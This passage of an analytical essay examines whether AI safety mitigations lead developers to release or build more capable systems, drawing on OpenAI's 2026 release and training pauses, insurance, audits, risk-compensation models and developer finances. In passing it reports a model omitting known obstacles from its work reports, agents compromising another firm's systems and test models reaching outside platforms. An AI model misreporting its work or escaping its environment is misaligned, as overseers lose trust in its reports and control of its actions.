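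OpenAI cancelled a release that was weeks away, which is good evidence that the condition was real. It is less clear what allowed OpenAI to release the later model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work.

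That is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been far better than GPT-6.1, but a comparison with the older GPT-6 Astra can't show whether it was. OpenAI may have fixed the worst of the problem, decided to tolerate what remained, or relied more on outside controls such as monitoring. Only a fix would make the release a clear case of a mitigation leading a developer to allow deployment.

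OpenAI also set conditions for training. A safeguard can therefore affect capability investment without involving customers, because the company needs it to continue building the stronger model. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. A few smaller experimental runs remained on hold at the start of September.

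Later that month a research model gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company's statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it cut off the models' internet access, had teams of agents search for ways out of their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. Anthropic reported similar incidents in 2026, in which test versions of its models reached outside platforms. Both companies have said that it would make sense to pace development.

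In both of its pauses, OpenAI clearly made safeguards a condition for resuming, and by its own account it was waiting for them. But OpenAI never meant to stop for good, so better safeguards could at most have shortened each pause by days or weeks. Safeguards also use resources after a pause ends. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the supply of chips is fixed, then of every 100 units of computing power, about 83 would go to the work and 17 to monitoring it. Monitoring could therefore keep slowing the work after the pause, until OpenAI buys more chips or finds a way to monitor with less computing power.

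### Insurers, auditors and governments

Insurance can let a firm adopt an AI system that would otherwise be too risky for it. Take a small firm that would save $50,000 a year with an AI system but has a 1% chance each year of a $2 million claim, which would bankrupt it. The expected loss is only $20,000 a year, but the owner won't risk bankruptcy. If an insurer covers the claim for $30,000 a year, the firm can adopt the system and still save $20,000 a year. If the firm's policy excludes AI, the firm won't adopt the system. A mitigation that halves the risk will then lead to adoption only if the insurer drops the exclusion or the owner becomes willing to accept the remaining risk.

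Insurers are both limiting and expanding cover for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in January 2026. In 2025, the Canadian firm Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. A customer that lowers its system's failure rate can get an audit certificate and then insurance, after which the customer's lawyers may approve the system.

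But a lower average failure rate may do little to reassure an insurer. If 1,000 firms like the one above had independent risks, about ten would claim in a typical year, for a total of $20 million. If they all used the same model and somebody discovered a flaw in it, they could all claim at once, for $2 billion. Insurers also need to know how attackers will behave. If attackers had used the stronger methods behind the later 16.7% rate, an insurer that had priced a policy on the 1.4% attack rate of November 2025 would have charged about a twelfth of what it needed to.

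Auditors also have to choose a test, and they can disagree. OpenAI had outside groups examine GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute placed it among the leading models in cybersecurity, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. On biological risks, Sequitur Research found large improvements in capability where OpenAI had found little change. If a regulator required "an independent evaluation" without naming the test, developers could choose the evaluator most likely to approve.

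Outside reviewers also lacked the final say over the pauses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched every one that affected its production safeguards. The groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

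Governments have argued that this kind of checking will increase the use of AI. Britain's technology department said in 2024 that assurance (measuring and communicating whether a system can be trusted) builds the confidence needed for adoption. It counted about 524 firms selling AI assurance in the country. This is evidence of a market for checks, but the firms' clients might have used just as much AI without the checks. To support its claim about adoption, the department would need to compare similar buyers offered the same product with and without an independent check. The claim is still plausible, particularly for buyers such as banks and hospitals, whose own rules may require an independent party to vouch for a system.

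### How a weak rule can lower safety

Regulators also have to decide whom to regulate. One company usually builds a general model and downstream firms adapt it, as a software firm might when it turns a chatbot into a tool for insurance brokers. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this arrangement as a game. The regulator moves first and sets minimum safety levels. The developer and the downstream firm then bargain over how to share the revenue, and either can walk away, leaving both with nothing. If they agree, the developer builds the model to some level of safety, and the downstream firm can add more before the product goes on sale.

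Invented numbers can illustrate the simplest version of the game. Suppose revenue is twice the final level of safety and the two companies have agreed to split it equally, so each receives an amount equal to that level. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, because beyond that point a little more safety costs a company more than its share of the extra revenue. The final safety level is 1, and each company gains 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

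Now the regulator requires the downstream firm to sell nothing with a safety level below 0.8, which the product already exceeded. The developer can now add no safety itself and rely on the downstream firm to reach the minimum. The developer loses 0.2 in revenue but saves 0.25 in costs, so it is better off, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.8. The downstream firm still gains 0.16, which is better than walking away.

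| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's gain | Downstream firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for the finished product only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 for the developer's model, 1.2 for the finished product | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the last row, the regulator sets a safety minimum for both companies, which raises safety and both companies' gains. Each company wanted the other to do more, and the rule requires both to do so. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules that apply only to downstream firms can backfire in a wide range of settings. The main requirements are that, without the rule, the developer would have invested in safety and the downstream firm would have made a profit.

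In Tsoy's model, discussed earlier, firms did less safety training when their provider did more. Here the developer does less because the law requires someone else to make up the difference. Buyers may be unable to tell, because every product would meet an official minimum. This could reassure an insurer or a cautious customer even as products became less safe. The game is highly simplified, and Laufer and colleagues do not claim to have observed the effect in a real industry. But it suggests that a government hoping to promote adoption through downstream certificates should also look at what the developers of the underlying models do.

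### Reassurance that goes too far

Guest and colleagues call one version of this danger the "false sense of security" problem. Some work on making AI behave as intended may lead people to underestimate the risk from a system, or from AI in general, and so to skip precautions they would otherwise have taken, such as a licensing scheme for the most powerful systems. The insurance broker made this mistake on a small scale when it judged its assistant by the letters alone.

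A deployment can also do harm when everyone judges the risk correctly. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for society to benefit. Suppose a release is worth $100 million to the developer and another $100 million to its customers. An accident would cost $10 billion, of which the developer would pay $1 billion. The developer releases the system if the chance of an accident is below 10%, but society as a whole gains only if the chance is below 2%. A mitigation that cuts the chance from 15% to 5% therefore gets the system released and leaves society $300 million worse off on average. A further cut to 1% would make the release worthwhile for society as well.

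To counter false security, Guest and colleagues recommend outside auditors, clearer statements about whether a method will still work on more capable systems, and ways to withdraw or change a system after release. Better information does not help with the dangerous valley, because the developer already knows the risk. For that problem, they suggest giving regulators the power to block a release, or finding another way to hold developers to society's tolerance for risk.

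It doesn't follow that researchers should leave visible failures alone. Critics of training AI on people's ratings of its answers have argued that it removes bad-looking behaviour, hides deeper problems and so relieves developers of the need to solve them. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method, replies in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that if researchers had held it back, developers would have run into the same surface problems and either adopted the method later or patched the problems with cruder tricks. He thinks the objection depends on "an unreasonably optimistic model" of how superficial problems push people towards deep solutions. He adds that researchers who want to study the underlying problems can still train models without the method.

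The events of 2026 partly support Christiano. OpenAI saw a failure in GPT-6.1 Astra, held the model back, and within two months released a successor that was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles out of its reports. It made larger changes after its agents broke into another company's systems in July, rebuilding parts of its research environment, extending its monitoring and beginning to apply its alignment methods at more stages of training. A failure that harms outsiders may force changes that an awkward test result does not, but that is a poor reason to leave a known weakness in place until somebody gets hurt. Christiano's reply is also mainly about developers, who can examine their own models for less visible problems. Insurers and customers often have only the visible failures to go by, so they lose a warning sign when a developer removes those failures.

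## Whether developers answer lower risk with more capable systems

A developer whose systems have become safer can carry on as before at lower risk, or it can offset the improvement by building or releasing something it would otherwise have thought too dangerous. Economists have argued about the second response, known as risk compensation, for half a century, mostly with evidence from cars.

### Evidence from driving

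A driver who goes faster saves time but is more likely to get hurt. A seat belt makes crashes less harmful, so driving faster adds less to the driver's expected injuries, and some drivers will speed up. We can't tell from theory by how much. Drivers might keep all the added safety, trade all of it for speed, or end up less safe than before.

American regulators began setting safety standards for new cars in the 1960s. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) found evidence that drivers had taken somewhat more risks since then. Peltzman thought the rules encouraged less careful driving by making accidents less harmful to drivers. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) described his result as more deaths among people outside the cars offsetting the lives saved inside them. Robertson pointed out that other researchers had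 found that seat belts and better car design greatly reduced deaths.

Later estimates of compensation using similar methods were mostly smaller. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but much less than the engineering benefit. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or none.

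National totals can mislead, because careful drivers may be the first to buy safer cars. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, therefore followed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Of these, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, although government engineers had estimated that early airbags would cut the chance of injury by 20%. Winston and his co-authors inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips.

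That inference is shaky for airbags, which help only once a crash has happened. The sample contained just 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, too few to reveal a 20% reduction. The researchers also didn't know how fast anyone drove. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that most work in the field can't separate a device's effect from drivers' response to it. Police reports leave out trips without a crash, and controlled tests remove the danger that drivers would be responding to.

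Motor racing gives a clearer case of full compensation. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 did not change the number of driver casualties. Racing drivers may compensate more than commuters because going slightly faster can win them a race, while it saves a commuter only a few minutes. If so, an AI developer's response should depend on how much it stands to gain from a more capable system.

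### A model with one developer

A short model from 2024 applies the same reasoning to a single AI developer. Outsiders first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The probability that no catastrophe follows, which the model calls survival, is

e^(−C/S)

More capability lowers the chance of survival, and more safety work raises it. The developer's payoff is zero after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise. The constant k is how much better off the developer would be with no risky AI at all than after a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is therefore

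e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Suppose the developer raises C slightly. The payoff from surviving grows by a proportion of 1/(C + k) per unit of C, while the chance of surviving shrinks by a proportion of 1/S. Raising C is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the loss, so the developer stops where C + k = S. Its best choice is

C = S − k

or zero if S is smaller than k.

With k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is e^(−1/2), or 61%. If outsiders double the safety work to S = 4 and the developer stays at C = 1, the chance of survival rises to 78%. But the developer's best choice is now C = 3, which lowers the chance of survival to e^(−3/4), or 47%. The extra safety work therefore makes a catastrophe more likely, even though the developer understands the risk perfectly and its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9.

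In this model, safety work lowers the risk of adding capability, so the developer adds more of it, sometimes enough to make survival less likely. The effect on survival depends on k, which measures how much better the developer considers life without AI than a catastrophe. If k is zero, the developer chooses C = S, and survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If k is negative, survival improves with safety work. If k is positive, which seems the most natural assumption, survival falls with safety work.

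A developer that overestimates the safety work takes even more risk. Suppose it believes that S is twice its true value. With k = 1 and a true S of 2, it chooses C = 3 and thinks it has a 47% chance of survival, but the real chance is 22%. This error adds to the danger, though the developer compensates even when it estimates S correctly.

The model leaves out any safety work by the developer itself. It also assumes that the developer responds immediately, but building the more capable system may take months, and until then the safety work still reduces risk.

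### Whether accidents are what limits the developer

The developer in this model can always gain by raising C, as long as it survives. Real developers face other limits, such as the state of the technology, the cost of computing power and the number of customers. The table shows what happens when such a limit caps C at 2 or 1, again with k = 1. Each cell gives the chance of survival, with the chosen C in brackets.

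| Safety work S | No limit on C | C at most 2 | C at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| 2 | 61% (1) | 61% (1) | 61% (1) |
| 4 | 47% (3) | 61% (2) | 78% (1) |
| 8 | 42% (7) | 78% (2) | 88% (1) |

If C can't exceed 1, doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 raises survival from 61% to 78%, because the developer can't respond by raising C. If C can't exceed 2, the same doubling leaves survival at 61%, because the developer raises C enough to cancel the benefit. Survival then improves only with the next doubling, from 4 to 8.

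The values in both limited columns fall before they rise, and flying followed a similar course. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Early improvements made mass air travel possible, and later ones made each flight safer because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

The effect of a mitigation depends on whether fear of accidents is holding the developer back. When the model came out, one reader objected that AI companies were not holding back much, and perhaps never would. In that case, they would already be going as far as technical and commercial limits allowed, and safety work would be straightforwardly good. The reader also thought that much safety research helps developers agree on how large the risks are, which makes the most optimistic developer less likely to press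 ahead alone. The model's author agreed that there was little restraint in 2024, but thought there was a good chance this would change once developers could build systems with enormous benefits and large risks.

OpenAI's decision in 2026 to stop training its most capable models until it had better safeguards suggests that fear of accidents has begun to limit capabilities. But those pauses lasted only weeks, so this fear was probably keeping the company only slightly below its other limits. In the model, a developer that chose C = 1 but could have reached 1.05 would move to 1.05 if safety work doubled, and survival would still rise from 61% to 77%. Compensation would matter much more if developers began holding back finished models for years.

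### What competition adds

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models companies that compete to build a risky technology. A curve shows the greatest safety each company can achieve at each level of performance. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, making a system with the same performance safer. But a company can also use the breakthrough to move along the curve to a more powerful, riskier system and outperform its rivals, who can do the same. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains that this competition can cancel the entire safety gain.

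In a simple example, two equally able companies compete for a fixed prize, and only the winner deploys its system. A company's chance of winning is its share of the two companies' combined performance. If the winner's system has performance p, it avoids disaster with probability e^(−p/S), so a larger S means less risk at the same performance. A disaster leaves the winner with nothing. When the companies are level, raising performance increases a company's chance of winning at a proportional rate of 1/(2p) and reduces its chance of avoiding disaster at a proportional rate of 1/S. These rates are equal at p = S/2, so both companies choose that performance, and the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−1/2), or about 61%, whatever S is.

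Suppose also that nobody can build a system with performance above 2. If S is 2, both companies choose a performance of 1. If a breakthrough doubles S, both choose 2 and the risk stays the same. If a breakthrough instead raises S to 8, both would want a performance of 4 but have to stop at 2, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 78%. In this example, a breakthrough lowers risk only if it is large enough that the companies would otherwise exceed the technical limit. Without a rival, a company could win the prize with the weakest and safest system.

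Modeling Cooperation concludes, counterintuitively, that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already taking as much risk as they can. Somewhat careful companies have more room to respond to it by building riskier systems.

In the model of Trager and colleagues, a breakthrough increases total risk only if it works at every level of performance and the rule that decides who wins has a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions restrictive and thinks this outcome is highly unlikely in practice.

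Safety methods that stop working on stronger systems can reduce risk because of that limit. In the two-company example, a method might raise S from 2 to 4, but only for systems with a performance of 1 or less. A company that went beyond 1 would lose the protection, so both stay at 1, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 61% to 78%. If competition is fierce, a method's failure to scale, which many safety researchers would see as its main weakness, may stop the companies from using the added safety to build more capable systems.

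These models assume that companies weigh risk against performance and respond to changes in either. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people do something similar. Paired participants each chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also added to a player's own risk of a setback, which applied only if that player won or tied. The researchers capped this risk at 10%, 60% or 90%.

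The researchers had planned to compare a 60% risk of a setback with a 90% risk. Participants chose the unsafe option about equally often at both levels, although risk compensation would predict more unsafe choices at 60%. They chose it more often when their opponent had just done so, and when they were behind rather than ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after the planned comparison showed no clear difference, so the patterns need confirming. The setback also hurt only the player. Still, the experiment suggests that developers could respond much less to lower risk than to a rival's latest release.

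Competition can also favour safety if accidents hurt sales, as in Tsoy's model. Firms in that model lose money through frequent small failures, which they and their customers notice. But companies racing for a large prize may never see the rare disaster they are risking.

Some companies also respond to outside pressure instead of weighing the risk themselves. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two situations in which developers choose safety measures sensibly. In one, a developer shares the safety advocate's goals but has to rush because a less careful rival is close behind. In the other, the developer makes concessions to safety-minded staff up to a fixed limit and lets them pick the measures. But a developer trying to satisfy regulators or the public will choose measures that look convincing to them. A mitigation that works well but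 is hard to explain might then have no effect on the developer's plans or its willingness to take risks, while a weak but visible one might win approval for a bolder release.

### When computing power gets cheaper

Competing developers also have to pay for performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask whether a change in the price of computing power makes a race safer. Each company in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If it spends an amount X_p on performance and X_s on safety, it gets

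performance p = B × X_p^β

safety s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the company doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. A and B stand for how productive the company is, and α and β for how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. θ is how much harder a system is to make safe as it gets more powerful.

When both amounts halve, performance falls, which makes safety easier, but the company also has less computing power to spend on safety. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that the odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by (1/2)^(α − θβ). If α and β are both one half and θ is 2, the odds are multiplied by 1.41, which raises an 80% chance of avoiding disaster to 85%. If θ is instead one half, the odds are multiplied by 0.84, and the chance drops from 80% to 77%.

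Jensen and colleagues solved the full model numerically, letting each company choose its own split. For identical companies, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is below that ratio. Experiments have shown fairly well how performance grows with computing power, but the researchers note that far less is known about safety. Nobody can therefore be confident which case applies to real developers.

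The results are different if only one company gets cheaper computing power. A large enough subsidy makes the race as safe as desired, because the favoured company can win easily and spend generously on safety. A small subsidy can do harm. Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that a company slightly behind may sacrifice safety for performance to try to catch up. It concludes that price changes alone are not a promising policy and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work better.

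A mitigation might itself lower θ by making strong systems easier to protect, which would make cheap computing power less dangerous. So two mitigations that cut today's failures equally could have opposite effects on a race if only one of them still works on stronger systems. In the example where a method that didn't scale reduced the risk, the method's limit deterred the companies from going further. Here nothing deters them, so a method that fails on stronger systems leaves them unprotected when they build those systems.

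### The dangerous valley

The discussion so far has covered only the losses that developers themselves risk. But other people bear much of the harm from an AI accident, so a release can benefit the developer but not society. Guest and colleagues describe this situation as a "dangerous valley."

In the earlier example, the developer accepted an accident risk of up to 10% because it would pay only a tenth of the cost. If the law made it pay half, its threshold would fall to 2%, the same as society's. A mitigation could then no longer lead the developer to release a system at a net loss to society, provided it judged the risk correctly and could afford to pay.

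The one-developer model also has a valley when it includes the public's interests. Suppose the public gains as much from C as the developer does but has more to lose, so that its k is 3 instead of 1. At S = 1 the developer does nothing risky, and the public's payoff is 3. At S = 2 the developer chooses C = 1, and the public's expected payoff falls to 2.4. It rises to 2.8 at S = 4, which is still less than 3. At S = 8 it reaches 4.2, so the public is better off than before the safety work began.

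Guest and colleagues point out that developers face a similar decision when they start or continue training a model, since a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous before its release. Regulators and the public can also help push society into the valley if a partial improvement persuades them to drop their opposition. Guest and colleagues therefore also suggest limiting how many developers can make these decisions alone. If ten developers were each able to release a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the risk could decide for everybody.

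Competition can create a valley even if developers bear all the harm themselves. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses a game in which two players each decide whether to let an AI system design a better successor, which designs a better one in turn. A player who goes ahead gains 1. Each project causes expected damage r to each player, so if both go ahead, each gets 1 − 2r.

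| Damage r per project | What both players do | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | Hold back | 0 |
| 3/4 | Go ahead | −1/2 |
| 1/4 | Go ahead | 1/2 |

At r = 3/2, going ahead hurts a player more than it helps, whatever the other does. At r = 3/4, each player does better by going ahead. If the other holds back, going ahead earns the player 1/4 instead of nothing, and if the other goes ahead, it reduces the player's loss from 3/4 to 1/2. Yet both would prefer that neither had gone ahead. Conitzer treats the three values of r as different views of the danger, but they can also represent a technology that becomes safer over time. In that case, a mitigation that halves r from 3/2 to 3/4 starts a harmful race. Both players are better off going ahead than if neither had only when r falls below 1/2.

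This result depends on the second project adding to the danger. At the other extreme, either every such project ends in disaster or none does, so a second project adds no danger. Both players then gain 1/4 by going ahead at r = 3/4, so for them there is no valley. But a race can happen even at r = 3/2. Both players would still do better by holding back together, though one who expects the other to go ahead loses less by joining in. Conitzer suspects that the real situation is between the two extremes and that players could end up in the bad outcome out of habit, because everyone has always pushed ahead.

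### From riskier systems to more investment

These models predict how capable or how risky a system developers will choose, but not how much they will invest in building stronger ones. In the one-developer model, C rises from 1 to 3 when safety work doubles, but C also covers how widely the developer deploys the system. If the developer had already built the stronger system but kept it in the laboratory or sold it to only a few customers, it could move to C = 3 without investing more in capabilities.

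If the developer has to train a new system, the investment depends on how much computing power each unit of C takes. The model measures C by its value to the developer and doesn't give it a price. With invented figures, if each further unit of C doubled the computing power needed, moving from C = 1 to C = 3 would require a training run four times as large. If each unit multiplied it by ten, the run would have to be a hundred times as large, and the developer might be unable to get the money or the chips. Estimating the effect on investment therefore requires the cost of extra capability, the share of it that needs new training, how much the developer can afford, and a forecast of what it would have spent without the mitigation.

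The technical limit could also move. Modeling Cooperation admits that its model ignores the chance that a safety advance encourages researchers to develop technology that extends it. This is a serious gap for the question of investment, because a company that has reached the limit can't respond to greater safety by building a riskier system today, but it can pay for research that would let it build one next year.

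Of these models, the one by Jensen and colleagues comes closest to describing investment, because its companies buy computing power. Jensen and colleagues report how the price affects safety, and not how safety affects total spending, but their equations give an answer in a simple case. Suppose there are two identical companies and a system is no harder to make safe when it is more powerful, so θ is zero. Each company then spends

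σ × β × V / 4

on computing power for performance, where σ is the probability that no disaster occurs and V is the value of the prize. A company gets the prize only if there is no disaster, so a safer race is worth spending more to win.

If a mitigation raises σ, the chance of avoiding disaster, from 80% to 90%, spending on performance rises by an eighth. If developers think the chance of disaster is only 5%, even a perfect mitigation would raise that spending by about 5%. Total purchases of computing power might rise less or even fall, because companies would need less of it for safety. The prize, unlike σ, has no upper limit. If fewer failures let the winner sell to twice as many customers and the prize doubles in value, spending on performance doubles too.

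## How extra revenue becomes spending on more capable AI

In the racing models, a company buys as much computing power as the prize justifies. A real developer first has to get the money from customers or investors, and then has to find chips to rent. A mitigation that wins new sales can provide some of that money, but much of each new dollar is spent on things other than stronger models.

### Where a dollar of revenue goes

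The best figures come from Anthropic, which filed its accounts in October 2026 before its initial public offering. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion. The table shows what it spent per dollar of revenue. The first three rows use the breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and the last uses the $693 million operating loss in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

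| Use of the money | Cents per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|
| Computing power to serve paying customers | 15 |
| Partners' fees and marketing | 19 |
| Computing power for training, research and the company's own use of Claude | 36 |
| Staff and everything else | 34 |

The rows add up to 104 cents because Anthropic spent slightly more than it earned. The 36 cents is partly an estimate. It includes some computing power for work that builds nothing new, such as office staff using Claude, but it leaves out researchers' salaries, which are in the last row.

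These are averages, and an extra dollar may be spent differently. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by $15.1 billion and its spending on computing for research and internal use rose by about $4.7 billion, or 31 cents per additional dollar of revenue. This figure doesn't show how much of the extra spending was caused by the extra revenue, because Anthropic would have expanded its research even if sales had grown much less. In early 2025 it was already spending slightly more on computing power for research than it earned in total, and investors covered the difference.

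Less is public about OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. It also puts OpenAI's planned spending on computing power in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 figure. Together, these estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on computing power for research in 2025. According to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.07 billion, so it spent roughly 60 cents on research computing per dollar of revenue. Its total costs were $34 billion, so it could not have paid for this research from sales alone.

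Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research in 2024, but only about a tenth of that on the final training runs for models it released. The rest went on things such as experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Extra revenue may therefore pay for many more experiments before it pays for a larger model.

Serving costs, by contrast, grow with use. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, ten times as much use costs roughly ten times as much. If the insurance broker pays a flat fee for each licence, and its employees write twice as many letters with the assistant because it invents fewer clauses, the developer's cost of serving the broker doubles while its income from the broker stays the same. The mitigation then leaves less money for research, at least until the developer raises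 the fee.

There is still a reason to expect spending on training to rise with use. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* points out that a developer can get better answers by training a model for longer or by using more computing power for each answer. Suppose that 1% more training lets the developer answer each request with 1% less computing power, at the same quality. The cheapest plan is then to spend as much on training as on answering requests, say $10 billion each. If the number of requests doubles and the developer keeps the same model, the cost of answering them rises to $20 billion, for a total of $30 billion. Spending $14.1 billion on each would give the same quality for a total of about $28 billion. Doubling use therefore justifies 41% more training, even if the developer doesn't want a stronger system for its own sake.

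OpenAI's even split in 2025 fits this reasoning. Anthropic's figures for early 2026 fit it less well, because research and internal use took about two and a half times as much computing power as paying customers did.

### Money that arrives before the revenue

Investors pay for future profits, so a developer can raise money against sales it has not yet made. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is about 25 times its annual revenue at the autumn rate. If this multiple stayed the same, an extra $1 billion of yearly revenue would add $25 billion to the valuation, and selling new shares worth 2% of the company would raise an extra $500 million. But the multiple changes with investors' expectations of growth, so news of a safer product could raise the valuation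 before any customer buys it, and a disappointing quarter could reverse the gain.

Developers can also borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when it was earning less than $9 billion a year. Most of the money pays for Google's AI chips. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, most of the losses are covered by Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips come into use.

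Broadcom's promise protects $30 billion of the debt. The interest rate is 5.75% on the largest protected part and 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion. The gap gives a rough idea of what reassurance might be worth to a lender, although the unprotected lenders are also repaid only after the others. If a mitigation made Anthropic's future sales look safer and cut the rate on the unprotected part by one percentage point, the saving would be $45 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spends on computing power every day. Any larger effect would come from lenders agreeing to lend more.

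### The relation and its unknown terms

The two routes combine into one relation:

extra capability investment = extra revenue × s × (1 + m)

Here s is the share of the extra revenue that the developer reinvests in capabilities, and m is the outside capital it raises for each dollar reinvested. If a mitigation brings in an extra $100 million, the developer reinvests 30% of it, and investors add a dollar for each dollar reinvested, then capability investment rises by $100 million × 0.3 × 2, or $60 million.

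None of the three terms is known precisely. The extra revenue depends on how many customers were waiting for that particular fix, which the surveys of firms don't measure. The industry's extra revenue also excludes sales that one developer takes from another. If the broker drops one developer's assistant for another's more reliable one, the second developer gains roughly the revenue that the first loses.

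A starting point for s, based on the accounts, is about 30 to 60 cents for computing power alone. But the accounts show how spending and revenue moved together, not what a developer would do with an unexpected dollar of revenue.

The value of m is the least certain, and it can be negative. Suppose a developer can get only $10 billion worth of chips for research and plans to pay for them with $4 billion of revenue and $6 billion from investors. If sales bring in an extra $1 billion, it can spend that on the chips, raise $1 billion less from investors and sell fewer shares. It has then reinvested all the extra revenue, but m is −1 and capability investment is still $10 billion.

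A developer that borrows against next year's revenue has to repay the loan out of that revenue, so debt brings investment forward more than it adds to the total. A developer may also hold money it has raised instead of investing it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. An estimate of m that counted every dollar raised as capability investment would have been far too high, although the cash may help persuade suppliers to sign long contracts.

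If s is between 0.2 and 0.6 and m is between −1 and 2, an extra $100 million of revenue leads to between $0 and $180 million of capability investment.

Economic models of AI don't yet narrow this range much. *GATE* (2025), a simulation that Epoch AI hosts online, comes closest to describing the whole loop. The first part of the model turns investment into effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, and allows for limits on how fast this can grow. The second part uses effective compute to automate tasks, and the third calculates how automation affects output, consumption and further investment across the economy. A user could represent a mitigation by letting the same effective compute automate more tasks, then compare the resulting path of investment with the original one to see how an early gain in usefulness builds up over the years. But GATE models the economy's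 total investment, so it can't show what share a single developer reinvests or how its backers respond.

### Revenue and spending in 2026

Companies and reporters often give revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The table combines run rates that Epoch AI collected, figures from later press reports, and quarterly revenue multiplied by four. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

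| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | – | About $9 billion |
| February 2026 | Over $25 billion | – |
| May 2026 | – | Over $47 billion |
| Second quarter × 4 | About $27 billion | $46 billion |
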